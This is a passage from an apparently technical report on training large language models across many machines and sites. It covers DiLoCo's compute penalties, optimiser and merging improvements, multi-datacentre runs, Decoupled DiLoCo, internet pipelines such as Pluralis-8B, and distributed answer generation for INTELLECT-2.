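More recent experiments with up to 128 copies suggest that it doesn't. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a 512-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.633 with ordinary data parallelism, 2.675 with eight DiLoCo copies and 2.863 with 64. A 178-million-parameter model, trained the ordinary way with about an eighth of the compute, reached 2.881. Splitting the larger run among 64 copies therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of the extra compute.

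Interpolating between the two ordinary runs gives a penalty of about 1.5 for eight copies, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure, and about 7 for 64 copies. If the penalty grew by a constant factor of 1.5 with each eightfold increase in copies, it would be only 2.25 at 64 copies and would reach about 6 at 10,000. In these tests, plain DiLoCo passed a sixfold penalty by 64 copies.

A large run might lose less quality, for two reasons. First, at 64 copies, DiLoCo's loss was 10.9% above that of ordinary training for the smaller model and 8.7% above it for the larger one, so the gap was again smaller for the larger model. Second, Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at 2 million tokens, about 32,000 per copy, but Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch grows with the number of copies, so a larger batch might have narrowed the gap.

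The penalty depends on how many copies train separately, not on how many chips the run uses, so a project can also reduce it by training fewer copies. If 10,000 machines were spread over 100 sites with fast internal networks, each site could train one copy with ordinary data parallelism, and the run would have 100 copies.

### Better optimisers and better merging

The choice of inner optimiser, the rule that each copy applies while it trains alone, makes a large difference. Belilovsky and colleagues compared several, including AdamW, Muon, SOAP and SPlus, on a 512-million-parameter model with *H* = 30. SOAP rotates each matrix of gradients so that its entries become nearly independent, then scales each entry as AdamW does. SPlus uses the same rotation but keeps only the sign of each entry. Both spread the random errors in an update more evenly over all directions, so no single direction is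 very noisy after averaging.

The penalties below compare each optimiser with its own result in ordinary training, again by interpolating between two model sizes:

| Inner optimiser | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, 8 copies | Loss, 96 copies | Compute penalty, 8 copies | Compute penalty, 96 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.958 | 1.5× | more than 8× |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.787 | 1.3× | 4.9× |
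| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.676 | 1.2× | 2.6× |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.663 | 1.0× | 1.6× |

With SPlus, 96 copies came close to the loss of ordinary training with AdamW. But a company with a single data centre can use better optimisers too. Compared with ordinary training with SOAP, the best in the table, SPlus with 96 copies has a penalty of about 2.4. These figures also exclude the extra memory and arithmetic that SOAP and SPlus need.

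Horoi and colleagues instead changed how the copies' updates are merged. The update to a parameter matrix is a sum of separate directions with different strengths, and in a plain average a few strong directions dominate. Their method, IsoLoCo, gives every direction the average strength before applying the outer momentum. With 64 copies of the 512-million-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 2.863 to 2.716 and the penalty from about 7 to 2.

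On the smaller model with eight copies, DiLoCo had a loss of 2.950, and IsoLoCo, which applies both halves of the correction, had a loss of 2.889. Weakening only the strong directions gave 2.894, while strengthening only the weak ones gave 2.931, so the strong directions caused most of the harm. IsoLoCo also works with Muon as the inner optimiser. Muon also evens out the strengths of the directions, so the two gains overlap, but with 128 copies the combination beat either method alone.

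Horoi and colleagues list strong compression as future work, though a run over home connections would almost certainly need it. SparseLoCo, which compresses its updates heavily, has been tested with up to 32 copies. With *H* = 50 and 512 million parameters, Sarfi and colleagues measured a loss of 2.78 with 8 copies and 2.88 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. By the rule above, those are penalties of about 2 and 4. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the loss was 2.36 with 16 copies and 2.34 with ordinary training, a penalty of only about 1.2.

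### The cost of synchronising less often

Charles and colleagues varied *H* from 1 to 300. Averaging after every step (*H* = 1) gave the worst results, which supports the finding that drift is not the only problem. Above *H* = 1, loss rose with *H*, but more slowly for larger models.

Horoi and colleagues tested the 178-million-parameter model with eight copies. Raising *H* from 30 to 240 cut traffic to an eighth, but it increased DiLoCo's loss from 2.950 to 3.008 and its compute penalty from about 1.6 to 2.5. IsoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo shrank from 2.1% to 0.6%, so better merging helps less when the copies train alone for longer.

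Sarfi and colleagues saw a similar effect over a narrower range. With eight copies of their 512-million-parameter model, DiLoCo's loss was 2.76 at *H* = 15 and 2.81 at *H* = 50. The run had only 2,445 steps, so at *H* = 50 the copies synchronised 49 times. Copies in a frontier-scale run would synchronise thousands of times and might have more opportunity to correct one another.

Letting the copies train during an exchange can reduce model quality further. *LACCO* (2026) tests several ways of doing this on a 134-million-parameter model with 16 copies. DiLoCo, which stops to synchronise, reached a loss of 3.143, while two earlier overlapping methods reached 3.353 and 3.445. LACCO's own method reached 3.154, so most of the extra loss from overlapping can be avoided, at least on a small model.

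### One model, post-trained twice

All these experiments concern pretraining. For post-training, Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* directly compares two post-trained versions of a much larger model, the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS-36B-Base. One was trained with AdamW on a conventional cluster. The other was trained with DisTrO, Nous Research's low-communication optimiser, on 24 nodes in data centres connected by the open internet. According to Nous Research, the nodes communicated entirely in the background, so training was as fast as on the cluster, and the internet-trained version scored better on a set of benchmarks.

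Nous Research made this comparison and has an interest in the result, though it released both models, so others can check the scores. The two runs used different optimisers as well as different networks, and each was done only once. Benchmark scores are also noisy. For example, SparseLoCo's 2-billion-parameter model beat its AdamW counterpart on four of five benchmarks despite its higher loss. The Hermes result is good evidence that post-training over the internet need not do obvious harm, but it is weak evidence about pretraining, where the model has to learn nearly everything from scratch.

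### What penalty to expect

Above a billion parameters, the controlled comparisons with 8 or 16 copies agree fairly well. The losses that Charles and colleagues reported imply a penalty of about 1.3, and those that Sarfi and colleagues reported for SparseLoCo imply 1.2. The perplexities that Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues measured for DiLoCo and ordinary training imply 1.4. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight copies performed as well on benchmarks as one trained with ordinary data parallelism.

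A factor of 1 to 1.5 is therefore a reasonable assumption for up to 16 copies. For about 100 copies, results from the best methods suggest a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, but they come from half-billion-parameter models whose copies exchanged uncompressed updates. For 10,000 copies, a factor of 6 is little more than a guess, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

None of these studies used more than 128 copies, and none combined dozens of copies with heavy compression on a model of more than 10 billion parameters. The largest comparison by compute, in Decoupled DiLoCo, used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Sarfi and colleagues considered an exact comparison for Covenant-72B too expensive to be practical, since it would have meant training a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in one data centre.

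## Can a company train one model across distant data centres?

A company with its own fibre can avoid the quality loss that comes from synchronising rarely. If the links between its sites are fast enough, the sites can average their gradients after every step, as chips in one building do, and the calculation is the same as it would be at a single site. Several large developers already train this way, but the distances they have disclosed are short. The evidence for training across a continent comes from smaller tests and calculations.

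### Who already does it

Google trained its first Gemini models, released in December 2023, across multiple sites and multiple clusters within them, according to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, quoted on the web page *Multicluster training*. Each group of 4,096 TPUs held a copy of the model, and all the groups trained in step. Google used this method, called data parallelism, again for Gemini 2.5, this time between neighbouring buildings, according to Epoch AI.

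Google also has sites further apart that would suit such runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes three in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles (24 kilometres) from each other and a fourth about 50 miles (80 kilometres) away. It expected them to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, one of the largest known runs. *Multicluster training* doesn't give the distance between them, but it quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply that mentions training jobs in "multiple datacenters in the same grid". One grid can cover many states, so those data centres could be neighbours or hundreds of kilometres apart.

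Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the company could join data centres around the world with links of up to 400 terabits per second, so that a customer could use them as one supercomputer. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of the same business, called training across data centres "inevitable". Neither named a model that Microsoft had trained over such links.

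Meta has published the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, but pretrained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several buildings. The Llama 4 figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of Llama 4 Behemoth's power draw, which implies about 32,000 chips. Either that estimate is too low or Meta used the larger cluster for other Llama 4 runs.

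Meta keeps tensor and expert parallelism inside one zone of a building, splits the model by layer between zones, and uses data parallelism between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. The links that carry it have between an eighth and a third of the bandwidth needed for every chip to send at full speed at once. Delays between buildings stay below 85 microseconds 99% of the time, compared with 40 inside a building. Light travels 17 kilometres through fibre in 85 microseconds, so the buildings can hardly be further apart than that.

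Equipment for longer links is now on sale. DriveNets (2026), a network supplier, announced that it had joined two clusters of NVIDIA H200 chips 52 miles (84 kilometres) apart at 111 terabits per second. Its validation compared racks at one site with a pair of racks at different sites, a far smaller setup than a frontier run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, Google introduced a network called Virgo in 2026 to make a whole campus work as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing hardware to connect distant clusters.

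### What changes between regions

Meta wants to train on millions of GPUs and doesn't expect to find enough power for them in one place. Li and colleagues therefore studied runs across regions more than 200 kilometres apart. They built a test network of H100 racks with spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre, and simulated the larger cases.

The data that sites exchange depends on how the company divides the model between them. If every site has a complete copy, the sites exchange gradients and parameters, and the amount of data depends on the size of the model. If each site has only some of the layers, the sites exchange intermediate results, and the amount depends on how much text is in the batch.

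Whether it was faster to use complete copies of the model or split its layers between clusters depended on the type of model. Li and colleagues cut the bandwidth between clusters to a sixteenth of what the chips could use. For an ordinary model with 17 billion parameters, complete copies were 28% faster. For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters and 128 experts, splitting the layers was 49% faster. Each extra expert adds parameters that the copies must synchronise, but the intermediate results sent between layers stay the same size because each token still passes through only a few experts. These tests used only 64 and 128 GPUs, but simulations of larger clusters mostly showed the same pattern.

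Long links also lose more data. In Meta's network, packets between regions go missing more than 20 times as often as packets within a building. Under the usual protocol, when a packet is lost, the sender has to resend it and everything sent after it. On a 500-kilometre link, a signal takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel there and back, so the sender can't respond to a loss any sooner. In those 5 milliseconds, a 400-gigabit-per-second connection sends another 250 megabytes.

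Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the training calculation unchanged, which excludes DiLoCo, because they did not want to complicate the work of the teams that tune and debug the models. If Meta's view is typical, companies will pay for a lot of fibre before they accept a different training algorithm.

### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometres

NVIDIA has tested exact training over a much longer distance than the one between Meta's buildings. It first trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago. It then used the same number of GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The two-site run kept over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

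To keep traffic on the long link low, NVIDIA averaged the gradients in three stages:

1. The chips at each site add up their gradients. Each chip finishes with the site's total for one piece of the list.
2. Each chip combines its piece with the matching piece from the other site.
3. The chips at each site pass the finished pieces to one another.

Only the second stage uses the long link. With 16-bit gradients, each site sends 680 gigabytes per update, regardless of how many chips it has. NVIDIA also split this exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

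The small number of chips made the test easier. NVIDIA doesn't give the batch size or the bandwidth between the sites, but if the chips were H100s and the batch was 8 million tokens, each update took about 11 seconds. Sending 680 gigabytes in that time requires about 500 gigabits per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the same batch in a third of a second and need about 16 terabits per second. Microsoft's stated capacity is 25 times that, so exact training of a model this size over 1,000 kilometres looks possible at frontier scale, though NVIDIA's test doesn't demonstrate it.

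### A design for 10 gigawatts

Epoch AI worked out what a much larger run would need, using a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster, the size it projects for the largest clusters by the end of the decade. The cluster would connect 23 sites in the eastern US with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would have 3.7 million NVIDIA GB200 chips, or about 9 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as Colossus 2.

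At 30% utilisation, these chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using all of this compute to pretrain a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active. This is deliberately a hard case, because a real developer would probably put much of the compute into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread over several sites.

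The critical batch size allows about 4.8 seconds per update. Epoch AI wanted each synchronisation to take no more than about 5% of that, or 240 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing while they waited, the run would then take only five days longer. The time has two parts:

**synchronisation time = travel time of the signal + data / bandwidth**

A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and the switches at each site add only 28 microseconds. Each site sends its values both ways round the network at once, and each link carries the equivalent of one full list of gradients in each direction. At 16 bits each, the 72 trillion gradients come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits). Sending them at 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds, which brings the total to about 220 milliseconds.

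The travel time in Epoch AI's design may be too low, because cables rarely follow the shortest route. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between Chicago and Ashburn, twice what 1,000 kilometres of straight fibre would need. Doubling the design's travel time would raise the total to about 240 milliseconds, which is the target.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, and 15 times the figure Microsoft gives for its network. The design needs this much mostly because it uses a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary model with 4 trillion parameters would need the same arithmetic per token but only about 330 terabits per second. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that splitting the layers between sites could suit a mixture-of-experts model better than the complete copies in this design.

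The network linking the data centres would add less than half of 1% to the cost of construction. Epoch AI estimates that buying and burying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, or $410 million in total. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the server racks another $150 billion.

The conclusion would hold even if this estimate were several times too low. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, so a ring of 23 links needs 345,000 transceivers. If they cost an extra $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion, or 4% of the cost of construction.

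### Why a company might build this way, or avoid it

A company would spread a run across data centres mainly to get enough electricity. Grids have enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Rock Springs, a gas plant in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that US grids could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if the centres reduced their demand for 22 hours a year. But this spare capacity is scattered, and Epoch AI doubts that all the plants in its design would be available.

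Smaller sites are also easier for utilities to accept. A utility that builds power lines for a 10-gigawatt campus loses a lot of money if its customer goes bankrupt, but it can find new customers for a few hundred megawatts. A sudden change in demand at a giant campus could also destabilise the grid. Even the largest US transmission lines carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. A company with several connected sites can keep adding sites after the first ones are full.

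A company would still have to wait for grid connections, unless it could start at the sites that were connected first or generate its own power temporarily. Epoch AI reports that connections of more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months, and every site in its design is larger than that.

However, long links add more places where a run can fail, and staff have to coordinate checkpoints and schedules across sites. The company needs skilled workers at each site and permits in many states, including permits for the cables between them. Epoch AI also warns that a scattered cluster, unlike a single campus, can't run training methods that need constant communication. If researchers find a better method of that kind, the scattered cluster loses much of its value.

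For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for and to spread runs across sites only when they have to, which it thinks will happen between 1 and 10 gigawatts. Meta's planned Hyperion site fits this prediction, since it alone would provide 40% of the design's computing power.

### Training that does not wait: Decoupled DiLoCo

At this size, chip failures could slow training more than the network does. If each chip fails once a year, 3.7 million chips have a failure every 8.5 seconds, or about one for every two updates. With ordinary data parallelism, each failure delays all 23 sites.

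Google's answer, published in April 2026, is Decoupled DiLoCo. It keeps DiLoCo's inner steps and outer updates but no longer requires the copies of the model to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system with two kinds of participant. Learners are groups of chips, each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the text. A central synchroniser, the syncer, holds the shared parameters and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. In Google's experiments, the process worked like this:

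1. Each learner trains continuously and reports after every step how many steps and tokens it has processed.
2. The model has 24 fragments. One is due for synchronisation at each step, so every fragment has its turn once in 24 steps.
3. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most experiments the quorum was a single learner.
4. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This is the grace window.
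5. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, combines their versions and applies the outer update.
6. It sends the new fragment to the learners. They replace their own values when it arrives and don't stop training in the meantime.

A learner that has broken down simply misses the update. When it returns, it copies the current state from another learner.

Learners may have done very different amounts of work since the last update, so the syncer gives each a weight:

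**weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)**

Suppose one learner has taken 24 steps of a million tokens each. Its weight is the 24 million tokens it has processed multiplied by its million tokens per step, which is 24 in units of a trillion. A learner at half the speed has taken 12 such steps and has a weight of 12. A third has lost half its chips and taken 24 steps of half a million tokens each. It has also processed 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6, because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

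The grace window was essential when learners ran at different speeds. Google trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight learners, using two types of TPU. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often updated the model from one learner at a time. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and still kept the chips busy 100% of the time.

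### How much time it saves

Google simulated failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails once a year. The table shows the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training. With one learner, the method is ordinary data parallelism. "Elastic" means that the run can continue on fewer chips after a short pause to reorganise.

| Simulated chips | 1 learner, not elastic | 1 learner, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
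|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Dividing a cluster among eight learners helps because each has an eighth of the chips and therefore an eighth of the failures. Eight learners with 1.2 million chips between them lose about as much time as one learner with 150,000, and the table shows 88% for both.

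The physical experiments used only on the order of a thousand chips. Google generated a list of failures for the imaginary cluster and removed a matching share of the real run's batch each time. This tests how the model learns when parts of the system keep disappearing, but not whether the syncer, the network and the recovery software would work with a million real chips.

The benefit also depends on how often chips fail. Meta recorded one unexpected interruption per chip every 5.8 years when training Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in Google's simulation, and eight learners would provide 11% to 20% more useful time than elastic data parallelism, compared with 52% more at Google's failure rate.

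A company has to weigh this gain against any loss of quality. If DiLoCo with eight copies needs 1.25 times as much compute for the same result, a gain of 11 to 20% doesn't make up for the extra compute, but a gain of 52% does. Google's own comparisons suggest little or no loss. Even with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, its 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text tests when trained with eight learners and 69.7 when trained with elastic data parallelism.

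The differences after post-training were larger, but neither method scored higher on every test. Without failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on a mathematics test and 18.6 on a knowledge test, while the ordinarily trained model scored 23.8 and 21.4. These scores are too noisy to rule out that Decoupled DiLoCo needs modestly more compute to match ordinary training.

Decoupled learners can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. Google trained a model with 2 billion parameters on four learners and added up to twelve more from time to time, keeping the total compute the same. With all twelve added, the run took 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism. With smaller additions, ordinary data parallelism was slower than with no extra chips, because reorganising the run took more time than the extra chips saved.

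### Training between regions on ordinary links

Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than Epoch AI's design because learners exchange one fragment at a time. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide.

Those speeds are enough because the learners send the model in fragments. At 16 bits per value, the whole model is 192 gigabits and would take 38 to 96 seconds to send, which is far too long to do after every training step. Each of the 24 fragments takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, and the learners can keep training while they send it.

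Greater distances would add little delay. If the regions were 15,000 kilometres apart, more than a third of the way round the world, a signal would take at least 75 milliseconds to arrive, less than a twentieth of the time it takes to send one fragment.

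## Can machines too small to train a whole model contribute?

DiLoCo and similar methods exclude small machines because every peer has to hold the whole model and the optimiser's values in memory. With AdamW, each parameter requires three 32-bit values, or 12 bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 840 gigabytes. A gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. A peer would need 35 of these cards, plus more for gradients and intermediate results. A peer with one card could train a model of at most 2 billion parameters.

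A peer can save space on the card by keeping the optimiser's values in the computer's main memory and using 16-bit parameters for the arithmetic. But 70 billion 16-bit parameters still take up 140 gigabytes, which takes six cards to hold. Owners of small machines can instead each train a few layers of the model, or generate answers for reinforcement learning while larger machines do the training.

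### A pipeline across the internet

A gaming card has enough memory for a single layer of a large model. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, puts one layer of Llama 3 70B at about 2 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, or roughly a billion parameters. Storing those parameters at 32 bits, along with the two values AdamW keeps for each one, takes 12 gigabytes. A 24-gigabyte card could hold all of this with half its memory left for everything else. The model has 80 layers, so 80 cards could hold one copy and pass intermediate results from one card to the next, as groups of chips do in a data centre's pipeline.

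A fixed chain of 80 home computers, though, would run at the speed of its slowest machine and stop whenever one left. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed chain with constantly changing routes. Several machines, called peers, hold the same group of layers, called a stage. Small programs called trainers, which need no GPU, send each piece of text through one peer per stage. They choose peers according to speed, so a machine twice as fast gets twice as much text. If a peer doesn't answer, the trainer sends the text to another peer in the same stage and avoids the silent one for a few minutes. Peers can also move to a stage that has lost too many members, after downloading its parameters. Training continues as long as every stage has at least one working peer.

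Ryabinin and colleagues used this method and 8-bit compression to train a language model on low-power T4 GPUs with connections slower than 200 megabits per second. The model reused its layers, so it stored about 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

### Why wider models need less bandwidth

A pipeline has to send data for every piece of text, whereas DiLoCo's copies of the model can train for half an hour without sending anything. But the amount of data a pipeline sends depends on the model's width (the number of values that represent each token between layers), not on the number of parameters.

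Ryabinin and colleagues noticed that this favours large models, because the arithmetic in a matrix multiplication grows with the cube of the matrices' size, while the data to send grows only with the square. They call this the square-cube law. Doubling a language model's width makes its weight matrices twice as wide and twice as high, which quadruples the arithmetic per token. The data sent per token only doubles, so there is twice as much computation per byte sent.

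The table shows the effect for a stage of four layers. It counts only the forward pass through the weight matrices and assumes that peers send 32-bit values.

| Width | Computation per token (FLOP) | Data sent per token | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 0.63 billion | 10 kB | 61,000 |
| 5,120 | 2.5 billion | 20 kB | 123,000 |
| 10,240 | 10 billion | 41 kB | 246,000 |

The law assumes chips of a given speed. A faster chip finishes its share sooner and needs a faster connection to stay busy.

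Width alone doesn't make a pipeline practical over the internet at today's model sizes. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe Pluralis-8B, a model with a width of 5,120 that Pluralis trained with outside contributors. Without compression, each passage of 4,096 tokens would require sending 671 megabits across every boundary between stages. This would take 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second, but the machines in the middle of the pipeline typically needed 0.28 seconds to process a passage. With the same chips, the model would have to be 12 times as wide for the computation to take as long as the transfer.

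### Compressing what passes between layers

Methods for compressing gradients work badly on intermediate results, because these contain less redundancy and each layer builds on the errors of the one before. Pluralis instead changed the model so that the results fit into a smaller message. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company also calls Protocol Models.

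It relies on the fact that each layer adds its output to the values it receives. The values that leave the tenth layer are therefore the token's starting values plus everything that ten layers have added. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict certain weight matrices so that every addition is a combination of the same few directions. Pluralis-8B uses about 51 directions, so a peer can send 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120:

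**values sent = (current values − starting values) × *U***

**values recovered = values sent × *U*ᵀ + starting values**

*U* is a matrix that lists the shared directions. Multiplying by it turns 5,120 values into 51 coordinates, and multiplying by its transpose, *U*ᵀ, turns them back. Every peer has *U* and a fixed table of starting values for all tokens, so peers don't have to send either one again. The recovery is exact because the layers never add anything outside the shared directions. The same method works for the gradients that travel back through the pipeline. For Pluralis-8B, this compression shrinks the 671 megabits to fewer than 7, which take about 0.03 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second.

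The transfer loses no information, but the restriction leaves the model with fewer trainable parameters. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion, and the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this does little harm because training pushes the restricted matrices towards a few directions anyway. They observed this in an unrestricted model with 2 billion parameters. They also report that their models learned as well over connections of 80 megabits per second as ordinary pipelines did at 100 gigabits per second. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that researchers outside the company have replicated the method on a model with a billion parameters.

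### The Pluralis-8B run

The Pluralis-8B training run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP to process 500 billion tokens. In total, 330 contributor machines took part, but only about 60 at a time.

Pluralis divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. It ran the first and last stages itself and opened the middle five to contributors. Machines in the same stage kept their copies similar by averaging 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background while they trained. They averaged a different 5% each time, so every parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

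The entry requirements excluded many home users. Contributors needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a machine might have to send and receive 113 megabits per second, or 186 if it averaged 32-bit values. A typical home connection uploads at 60 megabits per second, which is too slow for either. Gaming cards made up more than half of the contributed machines, but half of all machines had over 500 gigabytes of main memory, which suggests that many were servers rather than home computers.

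Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A new machine downloaded a checkpoint that was already out of date, so it spent 400 steps receiving averages and another 100 preparing its optimiser before its own updates counted. At about 50 seconds per step, this took seven hours, which would be most of the night for a volunteer who trained only overnight.

The run settled at about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could have performed at their peak rate. The data-centre baseline, a similar model on eight H100s, processes 6.7, so the run was 63% as efficient. The ratio is nearly the same for utilisation, which was 24% for the run and 40% for the baseline. Even the whole pool was small by data-centre standards, since about 26 H100s at the baseline's efficiency would have trained the model just as fast.

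Slow chips were not the main reason for the lower efficiency. Bandwidth above the minimum of 200 megabits per second made no difference, but machines with the longest network delays processed 40% less than those with the shortest. Part of this gap came from the hardware, because the machines with short delays often had the L40S, a data-centre card that performed especially well in this run.

Avraham and colleagues compared the model's loss with that of a run on a dedicated cluster. The cluster run covered 27,000 of the full run's 60,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower over those steps. When many contributors left at once, around step 40,000, the decentralised run's loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. These results are good evidence that pipelines can keep training on unreliable machines. They show little about how much the compression affected the loss, because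 the cluster's model used the same restricted matrices and sparse averaging.

### How much of the computing power came from outsiders?

Early in the run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed that the company operated 92% of the computing power and contributors only 8%. The contributors' share grew a lot after that. Avraham and colleagues do not report a final figure, but their measurements for steps 20,000 to 30,000 allow an estimate:

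| Part of the model | Machines | Combined peak rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 layers | 8 from Pluralis | 4,030 | 39% |
| Middle 20 layers | 20 from Pluralis, about 60 from contributors | 27,658 | 19 to 22% |
| Last 6 layers | 16 from Pluralis | 8,061 | 36% |

The first and last rows both work out to 504 trillion FLOP/s per Pluralis machine. If the company's 20 machines in the middle stages had the same cards, Pluralis supplied about 22,200 of the total 39,700 trillion FLOP/s, and contributors supplied the other 44%. That is about 290 trillion FLOP/s per contributor, which is plausible for their mix of cards.

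The contributors' share was smaller when measured by useful work, because chips in the middle stages were idle more of the time. Those stages did about 56% of the run's useful arithmetic. Contributors' chips did about 35% of the run's total if they were as busy as the Pluralis machines beside them. The contributors' share by either measure was slightly lower over the whole run, because Pluralis trained alone for the first 5,000 steps.

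The run also depended on Pluralis in ways these percentages don't measure. Pluralis's machines did all the averaging, because an unreliable machine in that role would have disrupted the others, and Pluralis decided who could join. It also had machines in every stage, so it held the whole model, while contributors never held more than one stage.

### Could such a pipeline grow?

Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models should be easier to train this way. They cite the square-cube law and also point out that network delay stays the same as each stage does more computation, so the delay takes up a smaller share of the time.

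The number of machines is harder to increase. The last stage was the bottleneck in Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis didn't add machines to it because more copies would have drifted further apart. Pluralis also capped contributors at 60 and turned away two-thirds of the 612 applicants. If a stage could use only 16 machines and each stage held one layer, a model with 100 layers would have room for 1,600 machines. Sixteen isn't a proven maximum, and each machine could be a server with several chips, but a pipeline can't use an unlimited number of small machines.

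More stages also mean more trips across the internet. In Pluralis-8B, every intermediate result went back to a trainer before it reached the next stage. For Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, Pluralis let peers pass results directly to each other. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes that run as a systems test of 62.4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, this is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixth of what the 8B run used.

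Expert parallelism can also divide a model among small machines. Epoch AI lists two methods that do this over the internet, Learning@home from 2020 and SPES from 2025.

### Generating answers for reinforcement learning

Machines that only generate answers need much less memory than machines that train, because they store no gradients or optimiser values and can use 16-bit parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on three 24-gigabyte cards. Training it with AdamW at 32 bits would require 384 gigabytes, or 16 of those cards.

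Machines that generate answers also have little to send. Each one downloads the latest model, writes answers to a set of problems and uploads the text. It never has to exchange gradients or wait for the others.

Prime Intellect used this division of labour to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute machines to generate answers, while a small group of trusted machines updated the model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated answers, using about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

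The training method accounts for part of this ratio. It compares a group of answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups, so the contributors generated many answers that the training machines never processed.

### Why slightly old copies are good enough

If every machine had to wait for the newest model, most would be idle during each download. Sending 64 gigabytes at 500 megabits per second takes 17 minutes. INTELLECT-2 therefore let contributors keep working with an older version while the next one downloaded. In runs of this kind, the copies of the model that generate answers are often two to five updates behind.

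The delay does little harm because one update changes the model only slightly. A copy that is a few updates old still writes answers much like those of the newest version, and a correct solution to a maths problem is correct whichever version wrote it. The training machines also recompute each answer's probabilities with the model as it stands at the start of the update, rather than relying on the old copy's probabilities, and use the results to calculate how to change the model.

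This tolerance has limits because, as the model changes, its old answers become less typical of what it would now write. The system usually rejects answers from outdated versions. The relay servers that distributed INTELLECT-2 kept only the last five versions of the model.

### How to check answers from strangers

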